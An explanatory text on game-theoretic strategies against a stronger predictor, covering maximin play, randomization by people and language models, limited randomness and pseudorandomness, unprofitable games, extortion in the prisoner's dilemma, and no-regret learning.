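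A three-player zero-sum game is just as hard to solve as a two-player general-sum game. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the other two gain in total. The original two players still face the same problem.

Finding a maximin strategy stays easy in a two-player general-sum game, because the linear program for it uses only the player's own payoffs. A weaker reasoner can quickly compute its security level from the payoff table, although that level may be much lower than what it could get against an opponent who isn't hostile.

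### Rules a person can carry out

Someone at a poker table or in a negotiation can't run a linear program, but may be able to follow a short list of rules prepared in advance. Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, calls such a list a "parametric decision list". The rules have to cover a family of games, because the player doesn't know the exact payoffs beforehand.

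For games with two players and two actions each, a short list gives an exact equilibrium. First look for a cell of the table from which neither player would gain by switching alone, and play your part of it. If there is none, randomize so that the opponent is indifferent between the two actions. Suppose the actions are heads and tails, and write Column's payoffs as b if both show heads, d if only Row does, f if only Column does, and h if both show tails. Row should then show heads with probability

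p = (h − f) / (b − f + h − d).

In the version of matching pennies where Row wins 2 for two heads and 1 for two tails, Column's payoffs are −2, 1, 1 and −1, so p = (−1 − 1) / (−2 − 1 − 1 − 1) = 2/5. The linear program gives the same answer.

Ganzfried compares this with memorizing the solutions of some example games and using the solution of the one with the most similar payoffs. If every payoff in the actual game is within ε of the memorized one, the borrowed strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε, because its worst-case payoff can be at most ε lower than in the memorized game and the value of the actual game can be at most ε higher. But close matches require many examples. In random zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1, twenty memorized games gave an average exploitability of 0.159, and 100,000 reduced it to 0.0077. Picking the action with the better worst case, which requires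 no memorizing or randomizing, gives an average of 1/15 (about 0.067), lower than with twenty examples.

A simplified quiz-show final shows how much a simple rule can give up. The leader has 5 dollars and the challenger has 3. Each secretly bets a whole number of dollars on answering a last question correctly, and whoever ends up with more money wins. Suppose both know that the leader will answer correctly with probability 0.6 and the challenger with probability 0.4. Ganzfried's rule has the leader bet 1 dollar with probability 1/8 and 2 dollars otherwise, which guarantees at least an 82.5 percent chance of winning, counting a tie as half a win.

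A leader who always bets 2 dollars doesn't need a formula or a coin. If the challenger predicts this, the best reply is to bet nothing, which leads to a tie at 3 dollars if the leader answers wrongly. The leader then has an 80 percent chance of winning, so the simpler rule lowers the leader's chance by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Ganzfried found short exact lists for several small games but did not test whether people can use them under pressure. Larger games may not have such lists. Even in the quiz-show final, the exact rule requires the leader to make the smaller bet one time in eight without letting the challenger predict when.

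## How much randomness does it take to be unpredictable?

A player who wants to randomize has to choose the right probabilities and then draw from them without falling into a pattern. A quiz-show leader who made the smaller bet in every eighth final would have the right probabilities but be easy to predict. People and language models often fail at both tasks.

### How well do people randomize?

*Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa, 2026) summarizes laboratory research showing that people who try to produce random sequences switch too often and make too few long runs. A hundred flips of a fair coin usually include a run of at least six heads or six tails, which looks suspicious to most people.

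Kim and colleagues had nine people play rock-paper-scissors against each other in 108 matches of 300 rounds. They scored the 216 resulting sequences, giving higher scores to those with fewer repeated patterns. When people had played against a computer that chose at random, their highest score was 84. Against human opponents, 20 sequences reached 84 and six exceeded it, with a maximum of 86. The researchers suggest that a human opponent can push a player out of a habit by exploiting it. Six sequences are weak evidence for this, and exceeding a human record doesn't make a sequence random.

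The players also barely exploited each other's habits. They chose the move that beats the opponent's most common recent move about 34 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. A habit does little harm against an opponent like this, but a predictor would exploit it far more consistently.

Professional athletes do better. A tennis server chooses a direction, and the receiver has to anticipate it because a men's first serve takes less than half a second to bounce. If both players mix correctly, serves to the left and to the right win equally often. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) tested this on nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fit the prediction closely. Women's fit less well, mainly in matches with lower-ranked receivers, though women still came much closer to it than the students in a well-known 1987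 laboratory experiment.

But equal win rates are mostly evidence about the receiver. A receiver who covers one side too little lets the server win more points there, whatever mix the server uses. The server's predictability shows up in the order of the serves, where Gauriot and colleagues found patterns among both men and women. Higher-ranked men had weaker patterns than lower-ranked men.

Zhu and Naikar (2026), in *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning*, trained programs to predict whether a first serve would go wide, at the receiver's body or down the middle. The programs were right about 49 percent of the time for men and 44 percent for women, compared with a third for blind guessing. Beating blind guessing doesn't prove that servers follow patterns, because a correct mix can favor one direction, and a forecaster who always named that direction would also be right more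 than a third of the time.

*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that soccer penalty takers scored equally often with each of their choices, and that their choices didn't depend on earlier ones. Penalty takers may find this easier than servers do, because they usually wait much longer between attempts and face a different opponent. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) reached the opposite conclusion about professional baseball and American football, so experience and high stakes don't reliably solve the problem.

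### Language models choose the wrong probabilities

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested the two tasks separately on six language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. To see which probabilities the models chose, Foster used a version of matching pennies in which one of Row's prizes, k, was 2, 4 or 8 times the basic prize. Row's payoff is listed first.

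| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, because this makes Column indifferent and Column's payoffs never change. Column plays Left with probability 1/k. (When k is above 2 the game is no longer zero-sum, so these mixes aren't worst-case guarantees. But each still leaves the other side nothing to gain from knowing it.)

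The prompt described the payoffs and asked for one choice, without mentioning randomness. Each decision took place in a new conversation. Foster also varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order of the actions in the prompt.

When k was 8 and the models reasoned before answering, each of the six played Top as Row in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. People make the same mistake. In a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt with the same payoff ratios, 96 percent of participants chose the action with the big prize. A Column player who expects this plays Right, which leaves Row with a payoff of 1 instead of the equilibrium average of 1.875.

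When k was 2, the models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. As Row, they played Top about half the time, which looked like correct mixing, but the split was even because Foster changed the order of the actions. A predictor who saw the prompt would have known their choice.

Foster read a sample of the replies for the two larger values of k, including 28 from Gemma and Qwen. In all 28, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action, so the models didn't fail for lack of theory. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

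Gemini reasoned at different levels in the two roles. As Row, it usually assumed that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, as a level-1 player would. As Column, it expected Row to go for the big prize and always played Right when k was 4 or 8, as a level-2 player would. These beliefs contradict each other, since Row's best response to a Column who always plays Right is Bottom.

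### Language models also fail at the drawing

Foster then tested random drawing alone, with no opponent or payoffs. Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, between 1 and 99 percent, and another letter otherwise. When one letter was more likely than the other and the models reasoned first, four of the six always gave the more likely letter. The other two, Luna and Nemotron, gave the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and 46 of 3,840 replies, respectively. A model told to take an action a third of the time would therefore almost never take it.

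Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same behavior in an earlier generation of models. Asked to answer "1" with 49 percent probability, the models answered "0" nearly every time. In a more realistic task, five models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes. All five worked out that they should choose the first gene 40 percent of the time, but they almost never chose it.

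Language models generate text by random sampling, but this produces varied answers only if the model assigns a substantial probability to more than one answer. Raising a setting called *temperature* makes unlikely words more likely. Foster tried this with models that answered without reasoning, and it pushed their choices toward an even split whether or not that was correct. As Column with k at 8, Gemma should have played Left 12.5 percent of the time, but raising the temperature moved its share from 28.1 to 31.7 percent.

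The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant may make it more predictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew the probability of each of their moves. The larger raw model won 34 percent of rounds and lost 49 percent. Meta's assistant version of the same model won 17 percent and lost 67 percent.

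Showing the models their own past choices fixed the totals but introduced a new pattern. Foster had each model make ten choices in a row with both letters equally likely. Five of the six came close to an even split, but only by switching letters 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas with fair coin flips only about 12 would. In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would be right at least 80 percent of the time and gain at least 0.6 per round.

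### A random-number tool repairs only the drawing

Foster next gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. This largely solved the drawing problem. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Even perfect random draws would have produced errors about this large by chance.

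In the game, the models still had to choose the probabilities, and some stopped using the tool when the big prize grew. Foster measured how much an opponent could gain against each model by choosing the opponent's best action using half of the model's replies and testing it on the other half. The table shows the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes, and how often each model used the tool when k was 4 or 8.

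| Model | Tool use, k = 4 or 8 | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

When Haiku and Luna have the tool, the gains against them are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma remained exploitable because it rarely used the tool when it mattered. Nemotron used it regularly but often with the wrong probabilities. As Column with k at 8, it played Left 30.6 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent. Even if Nemotron's draws were perfectly random, an opponent who always played Top against this mix would average 0.306 × 8 + 0.694 × 1, or about 3.14, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium.

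Foster recommends that anyone who knows the right probabilities give them to the model along with the tool. The tests calculated the opponent's gains from recorded replies, so they measure what an opponent could have won rather than what a real one would learn to win. Still, an opponent needs relatively few observations to start profiting, and what it learns from one copy of a model may work against other copies.

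### Why a player can't economize on randomness

One flip of a fair coin supplies one *bit* of randomness, so a player who flips a coin in each of n rounds of matching pennies uses n bits. Budinich and Fortnow proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2018) that a player needs all n bits to avoid losing on average to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Against a player with only (1 − g)n random bits, such an opponent can win an average of at least g per round.

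Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and the player has 700 random bits, so g is 0.3. The player flips a coin 700 times in private and uses some rule to turn the results, called the *seed*, into 1,000 moves. The rule can be as complicated as the player likes and can react to the opponent's moves. The predictor knows the rule but not the seed.

The predictor starts with a list of all 2^700 possible seeds, which are equally likely. Each round, it works out what the player would do with each seed still on the list and bets on the move that most of them produce. After seeing the player's actual move, it crosses off every seed that would have produced a different move.

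Let p be the fraction of the remaining seeds that lead to the majority's move. The predictor is right with probability p, so its average gain is 2p − 1, which is never negative. The predictor also learns something about the seed. Measured in bits, the length of the list starts at 700 and falls by one whenever the list halves.

- If the seeds are evenly split, the predictor gains nothing on average, but it crosses off half the list and so removes one bit.
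- If all the seeds agree, it removes nothing but wins 1 for certain.
- If 80 percent agree, it gains an average of 0.6. It removes 0.32 bits when it is right and 2.32 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.72. The gain and the bits removed add up to 1.32.

This sum is at least 1 for every p. The average number of bits removed is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Between p = 1/2 and p = 1, this curve falls from 1 to 0 and never drops below the straight line 2(1 − p) that joins its endpoints. The sum is therefore at least (2p − 1) + 2(1 − p) = 1.

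Over 1,000 rounds, the predictor's expected winnings plus the bits it removes must total at least 1,000. It can remove at most 700 bits, because the true seed always stays on the list, so its expected winnings are at least 300, or 0.3 per round.

A simple rule reaches this bound, and no rule can beat it. The player flips a coin in each of the first 700 rounds and then shows heads for the rest. The predictor breaks even on average over the first 700 rounds and wins all of the last 300.

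In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2018), Hubáček, Naor and Ullman extended the result to other repeated zero-sum games. If the equilibrium of a single round requires randomness, the amount needed for the repeated game grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

This isn't true of many general-sum games. In one of the paper's examples, both players earn 3 a round by cooperating. They can agree to cooperate until the last round, when each flips a coin, and to punish any earlier breach. Each player needs only one random bit, however long the game lasts. Being predictable in the earlier rounds does no harm, because each player is doing what the other wants.

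### Stretching a short seed

The predictor in the proof has to examine 2^700 seeds, or about 5 × 10^210, which no real computer could do. A player whose opponent has limited computing power can therefore use a *pseudorandom generator*, an efficient program that turns a short random seed into a much longer sequence that no efficient test can reliably tell apart from coin flips. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that passing every such test is equivalent to being unpredictable, meaning that no efficient method can guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time, even after seeing the sequence so far.

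A player who follows a pseudorandom sequence in matching pennies is almost as safe as one who flips a coin every round. If an efficient opponent could win noticeably more than it lost against the sequence, there would be at least one round that it won noticeably more than half the time. Against real coin flips, it would win that round exactly half the time. We could therefore test an unknown sequence by letting the opponent play against it and checking whether it won that round. This test would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

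Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, because no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes quickly. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if one-way functions exist, the number of random bits can grow as slowly as any fixed root of the number of rounds, such as the square root or the tenth root. The opponent's possible gain then becomes negligible as the game gets longer.

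If they don't exist, this defense fails even against opponents with realistic computing power. Hubáček and colleagues proved this for every repeated two-player zero-sum game in which neither side has a single action that is always at least as good as the others. In their proof, the opponent plays its own safe strategy while a learning algorithm works out how the player's hidden seed will affect the next move. Once the prediction is good enough, the opponent plays the best response. The proof guarantees the opponent a profit in only one round, far less than the 0.3 per round in the example above. They leave open how much more an efficient opponent could win.

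Cryptographers rely on generators that have resisted years of attempts to break them, but many programming languages use a weaker kind by default. The Mersenne Twister, which produced the computer's moves in Kim and colleagues' experiment, is good enough for most simulations, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive full outputs can calculate all the later ones. A generator designed for cryptography is therefore a safer choice for a player facing a capable predictor.

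### Randomizing in practice

A person can avoid most of these problems by using a physical device. The leader in the quiz-show final can flip three coins and make the smaller bet only if all three show heads, which happens one time in eight. In the modified matching pennies, Row can show heads with probability 2/5 by rolling a die, showing heads on a 1 or 2 and tails on a 3, 4 or 5, and rolling again on a 6.

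The player then has to do what the device indicates. A player who rejects a third heads in a row because it doesn't look random brings back the excessive switching that the coin was supposed to prevent.

The device also has to be private. A clock on the wall is no use if the opponent can see it and knows how the player converts the time into a move. A leaked seed is much worse than a leaked die roll or coin flip, which reveals only one move, because an opponent who also knows the generator can calculate every later move. If the seed leaks after 100 rounds of a 1,000-round game, the player can lose all of the remaining 900.

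The player is safest drawing each random move as late as possible. An opponent can steal a list of random moves prepared the night before, and anyone who copies a program that stores its seed also gets the seed. If the player flips a coin just before acting, out of the opponent's sight, the opponent has no earlier record to find and almost no time to use anything that leaks.

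## Why do the guarantees mostly disappear when interests are partly shared?

A maximin strategy guarantees the same minimum average payoff whether the opponent is hostile, selfish or friendly, so this guarantee carries over unchanged from zero-sum to general-sum games. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy is also an equilibrium strategy, and a player can expect no more than this minimum from a competent opponent. When interests partly overlap, a maximin strategy may not be part of any equilibrium, and a player may be able to expect more than the minimum.

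### Equilibrium play stops being safe

In this game, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell, one player would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column averages 6p from Left and 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p from Right. In equilibrium these are equal, so p = 1/2. By a similar calculation, Column plays Left half the time, and both players average 3.

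But Row's half-and-half mix earns 4 against Left and only 2 against Right. Column earns 3 either way, so Column can switch to always playing Right without lowering its own payoff, which leaves Row with 2.

To rule this out, Row has to look at its own payoffs, which average 6 − 4p against Left and 4p against Right. These are equal at p = 3/4, so playing Top three quarters of the time guarantees Row an average of 3 whatever Column does. Row's expected payoff in equilibrium is also 3, but it isn't guaranteed.

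The two mixes differ because the equilibrium mix is calculated from Column's payoffs, to make Column indifferent between its choices, while the maximin mix is calculated from Row's payoffs, to make Row's average the same whatever Column chooses. In a zero-sum game, Column's payoffs are Row's with the sign reversed, so both calculations give the same mix, and a switch that leaves Column's expected payoff unchanged also leaves Row's unchanged. In this game, such a switch can reduce Row's expected payoff by a third.

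A Column who cares only about its own payoff has no reason either to hurt Row or to avoid hurting it. The game theorist Robert Aumann notes that the usual case for equilibrium play can look circular, because each player should play its part only if it expects the other to do the same. Row could give a self-interested Column a reason to play Left by playing Top 51 percent of the time, and Row would then average 3.96. A hostile Column would still play Right and hold Row to 2.04.

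John Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable" because the equilibrium gives each player no more than a maximin strategy guarantees. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) discusses one of his examples, in which the first player's equilibrium strategy yields 1.5 in equilibrium but only 0.4 if the opponent switches strategy, while the maximin strategy guarantees 1.5.

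Harsanyi thought players of unprofitable games should use their maximin strategies. Aumann and Maschler considered such a game in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), they did not know what to recommend, though maximin seemed preferable to them.

People do leave the equilibrium mix when leaving doesn't lower their average payoff. In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had 30 students play an unprofitable game for 200 rounds. The two players, Row and Column, each had a safe action that always paid 1 and a gamble that paid 2 or 0. Row's gamble paid 2 if Column also gambled, and Column's paid 2 if Row played safe. In equilibrium, both gamble half the time and average 1. From round 24 on, each student unknowingly played against a computer that used the equilibrium mix.

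In the last 100 rounds, ten of the 15 students in Column's role gambled significantly less than half the time. A student in that role who always played safe would have cut the computer's average from 1 to 0.5 and still earned 1. This harm was probably a side effect of caution, since six of the 15 students in Row's role also gambled significantly less than half the time, even though playing safe in that role raises the opponent's average to 1.5.

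The study also included a zero-sum game with another 30 students. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *How do people play against Nash opponents*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) count 41 of the 60 students as inconsistent with the equilibrium mix. But a player can't rely on opponents to play the safe maximin strategy either. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) tested two unprofitable games, and neither equilibrium nor maximin play accounted for more than 53 percent of choices in either game.

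### A security level says little about a fair share

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 10,000 dollars for a used car and the seller would accept 6,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they gain 4,000. The buyer can always walk away, so the buyer's security level is a gain of zero. A seller who has correctly predicted the buyer's limit can ask for 9,900. If the buyer accepts, the seller gains 3,900 dollars and the buyer gains 100, which is still above the buyer's security level.

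Likewise, the receiver in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game had a security level of zero, so the sender's deception never pushed it below that level. In bargaining, a maximin strategy protects against a deal worse than no deal, but it doesn't affect how the two sides divide the gain.

A security level can also collapse because of an action the opponent would never take. Ismail shows this by adding an action to an unprofitable game, and the same method works in the game above. In the modified game, each player can also quit. A player who quits gets 0, and the other player loses 0.1 unless they quit too. Column averages 3 in equilibrium and so has no reason to quit. But if Column did quit, Row would lose 0.1 by playing either Top or Bottom, whereas quitting always gives Row 0. Row's maximin strategy is therefore now to quit, and Row's security level falls from 3 to 0.

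Maximin reasoning guards equally against an opponent who would give up 3 units to reduce Row's payoff by 0.1 and one pursuing its own interests. Ismail proposes judging each possible agreement by the worst outcome if the opponent either keeps to it or breaks it for its own gain. This restores the payoff of 3, but only against an opponent who doesn't act out of spite or by mistake.

### Several equilibria give the better predictor a choice

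In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. In general-sum games it can matter a great deal.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with two equilibria. One pays 4 to Row and 2 to Column, and the other pays 3 to Row and 5 to Column. If the players aim for different equilibria, both get nothing. Each player also has a safe action that always pays at least 2. If each player flips a coin to choose between the equilibria, they choose different ones half the time and average 1.75 each, less than the safe action guarantees.

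When the game repeats, a good forecaster can turn this problem into an advantage. Suppose Row starts by playing for the equilibrium it prefers, and Column predicts that Row will give in after about ten rounds without a payoff. Column can insist on the other equilibrium, earn nothing for ten rounds and then collect 5 a round. Over 100 rounds, Column gets 450 instead of the 200 it would get by going along with Row, while Row gets 270 instead of 400.

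Row makes no obvious mistake. Once Column clearly won't move, accepting 3 is better than getting nothing. Row could have used the same tactic only if it had been able to judge how long Column would hold out.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson described a more systematic way to exploit a player who adapts. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

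In a single round, defecting is always better and guarantees a payoff of at least 1, the security level. When the game repeats indefinitely, players can sustain cooperation by responding to each other's past choices.

An *extortion strategy* responds to the last round so that the extortioner's long-run gain above 1 is a fixed multiple of the other player's. For the rule in this table, the multiple is three. The fourth column shows the difference between the extortioner's probability of cooperating next and its last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

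| Who cooperated last round | Payoffs (extortioner, other) | Extortioner cooperates next with probability | Change in extortioner's cooperation | Extortioner's gain above 1, minus three times the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner | 0, 5 | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the other | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

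In every row, the last column is 26 times the one before it. The extortioner's cooperation always stays between 0 and 1, so over a long game its changes must average out to zero. The last column must therefore average zero too, which means that in the long run

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (other player's average − 1).

This argument holds however the other player behaves, so the other player determines how much there is to divide but can't change the ratio, even with a longer memory or a cleverer strategy.

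| Other player's strategy | Other player's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate half the time at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A victim who tries different strategies and keeps whichever scores highest will learn to cooperate every time. The victim is right to adapt, because this gains 0.91 more per round than always defecting, but it also gives the extortioner an extra 2.73. The victim ends up well above the security level of 1 and well below the 3 that both would get from mutual cooperation.

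The extortioner needs to remember one round, have a source of randomness, and face an opponent who will adapt to it. It doesn't have to predict individual moves, so a weaker reasoner can use the strategy too. But if both sides use it, each player's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so both players earn 1.

A victim who understands the situation can refuse to cooperate. Each round of refusal costs the extortioner three times as much as it costs the victim, which may persuade an extortioner who can change strategy to relent. Press and Dyson compare this standoff to an ultimatum game. But a fixed program can't change its strategy, so refusing to cooperate with it only loses the victim money, unless others see the refusal and treat the victim better as a result.

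People often refuse to cooperate fully with an extorter. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski matched volunteers with extorting or generous programs. The extorting programs outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because the volunteers facing them held back from full cooperation.

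Extortion also does badly in a population whose members all play one another. Extortioners earn only 1 from each other, while a lone player who always cooperates earns 1.91 from them, so cooperators will invade if higher-scoring strategies spread. Adami and Hintze showed this instability in *Evolutionary Instability of Zero-Determinant Strategies Demonstrates That Winning Is Not Everything* (2013).

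Extortion is a greater concern when the two sides come from separate populations, as firms and their customers do, because extortioners then rarely meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2013) that extortion does particularly well in that setting. It benefits the population that adapts more slowly, because the faster one keeps adjusting to its demands.

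### A third player removes the guarantee

Equilibrium play can also fail to protect a player in a zero-sum game with three or more players. Adding a bystander who loses whatever the other two players gain in total makes their game zero-sum, but it doesn't make their equilibrium strategies safer.

Opponents can also work together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two. Everyone flipping a fair coin is an equilibrium, and each player then averages zero.

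Now suppose two of the players agree to show heads every time. The third player, still flipping a fair coin, is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses 2 each time, an average of 1 a round. The third player could respond by showing heads as well, but the partners can prevent this by choosing their shared side each round with the flip of a coin only they can see. The third player then loses an average of 1 a round whichever side they show.

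The minimax theorem fails in this game if the two opponents are separate players who randomize independently. If the third player learns their probabilities before choosing, the third player can always average at least zero. If the third player has to reveal a strategy first, the opponents can hold them to −1. Choosing second is therefore worth 1 a round, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it is worth nothing.

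### When two maximin players beat every equilibrium

A maximin strategy can never guarantee a player more than they get in equilibrium, because a player in equilibrium could always switch to the maximin strategy. But two players who both use maximin strategies may get much more than they were guaranteed. In the unprofitable games above, they get the same as in equilibrium. In *Maximin vs Nash*, Seven (2026) announced a game in which both get strictly more than in equilibrium.

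| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **B** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **C** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player chooses A half the time, B a quarter and C a quarter, and averages 5.75. The maximin strategy is to play B with probability 5/8 and C with probability 3/8, which guarantees an average of 5.5. If both players do this, each averages 6.125.

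The economist Karl Schlag objected that a maximin payoff can't be higher than an equilibrium payoff. Seven replied that this is true of the guaranteed payoff, but players can actually receive more than the equilibrium payoff.

A weaker reasoner can do even better in this game if the predictor foresees the maximin strategy and acts in its own interest. The predictor's best response is to play B every time, which earns the predictor 7.625 and the weaker reasoner 6.5. By contrast, a predictor facing the equilibrium mix earns 5.75 from any of its three actions, and if it chooses C, the weaker reasoner gets only 2.5.

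Hargreaves Heap and Seven proved that when one player has at least two actions and the other has at least three, there are games in which maximin play beats every equilibrium for both players, and small changes to the payoffs don't reverse this. It can't happen if both players have only two actions.

However, the opposite result is just as robust, and it occurs even when each player has only two actions. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also compared the two approaches across all symmetric three-action games in which players only rank the outcomes, and neither approach did better overall. Their results undermine the assumption that playing safe must leave a player worse off when interests are partly shared, but they don't show how often it is the better choice in real dealings.

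### A middle course

*Safe Equilibrium* proposes a compromise between trusting the opponent's self-interest and assuming the worst. The player assumes that, with probability ε, the opponent will try to minimize the player's payoff, and will otherwise play a best response. The player chooses a best response to this combination. Setting ε to 0 gives a Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives a maximin strategy. The hostile part can also represent an opponent who isn't malicious but values the outcomes differently or is following another equilibrium.

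In one of the paper's example games, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The recommended strategy changes twice as ε rises. The last column gives the defender's average payoff when the attacker chooses the most damaging target.

| Assumed chance of hostility (ε) | How often to defend each target | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31.4% | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
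| 31.4% to 56.9% | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 56.9% | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

The middle row is a compromise, neither an equilibrium strategy nor a maximin one, but this defender doesn't need to compromise. All three strategies average −0.96 if the attacker behaves exactly as the model assumes, and the maximin strategy guarantees that average whatever the attacker does. In other games, such as Chicken, playing safe gives up some payoff against a self-interested opponent, so the choice of ε matters more.

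A safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard whenever ε is below 1, so it is no easier in general than finding a Nash equilibrium. The player also needs to know the opponent's payoffs and choose a value for ε. A weaker reasoner may have trouble with both, especially if the predictor can gain by appearing friendlier than it is. A maximin strategy requires neither the opponent's payoffs nor ε, so a weaker reasoner can compute it first and then consider how much more it could gain by trusting the opponent to act in its own interest.

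## Can a simple learning rule limit exploitation over many rounds?

A player who doesn't know its own payoffs can't compute a maximin strategy, and in a large game it may not be able to even if it does know them. If the same game repeats many times, the player can instead track how well each action would have done so far and shift toward the better ones. This requires little calculation and no model of the opponent. A weaker reasoner who plays this way is called a *learner*. In most of what follows, the predictor knows the learner's rule, and therefore the probabilities the learner will use next, but not which action it will randomly draw.

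### Regret

*Regret* is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned over past rounds than the actions the learner actually took. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, measures it per round:

regret = (total of the best single action − learner's total) / number of rounds.

If a learner earned 400 over 1,000 rounds and would have earned 450 by always showing tails, its regret is 0.05 per round. A rule is called *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

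No deterministic rule can limit exploitation in the worst case. Suppose the learner follows the leader, meaning it always plays the action with the highest total score so far. A predictor that knows this rule can work out the learner's next action. In the worst case, it can also make that action score 0 and every other action score 1, so the learner never scores. With two actions, one of them scores 1 in each round, so one must have scored in at least half the rounds. The learner's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best single action, is therefore at least 0.5 a round.

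Any rule that doesn't randomize fails for the same reason, however complicated. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives the example of matching pennies, where an opponent who can simulate a deterministic learner wins every round.

### The exponential weights rule

The best-known no-regret rule is *exponential weights*, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights. Suppose there are k actions and every payoff lies between 0 and h. The learner picks a small positive number ε, the *learning rate*, and gives every action a weight of 1. Each round then has three steps:

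1. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. Find out what every action would have paid.
3. Multiply each action's weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power of its payoff divided by h.

In an example from Hartline, ε is 1, so an action's weight doubles whenever it pays 1. There are two actions, A and B.

| Round | Weights of A and B | Chance of playing A | Action that pays 1 | Learner's expected payoff |
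|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | A | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | A | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5 | B | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3 | B | 1/3 |

The learner's expected total is 1.7, compared with 2 for always playing A or always playing B. Its learning rate was so high that it had almost stopped choosing B by the time B started to yield rewards. A lower rate would have protected it from that reversal, but lower rates also make the learner slower to settle on an action that really is better.

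The guarantee reflects both costs. The learner's expected total is at least

(1 − ε) × (total of the best single action) − (h/ε) ln k.

The best action can't earn more than hn over n rounds, so the learner falls short of it by at most εhn + (h/ε) ln k. The two terms are equal when ε is the square root of (ln k)/n. Dividing by n then gives

expected regret per round ≤ 2h √((ln k)/n).

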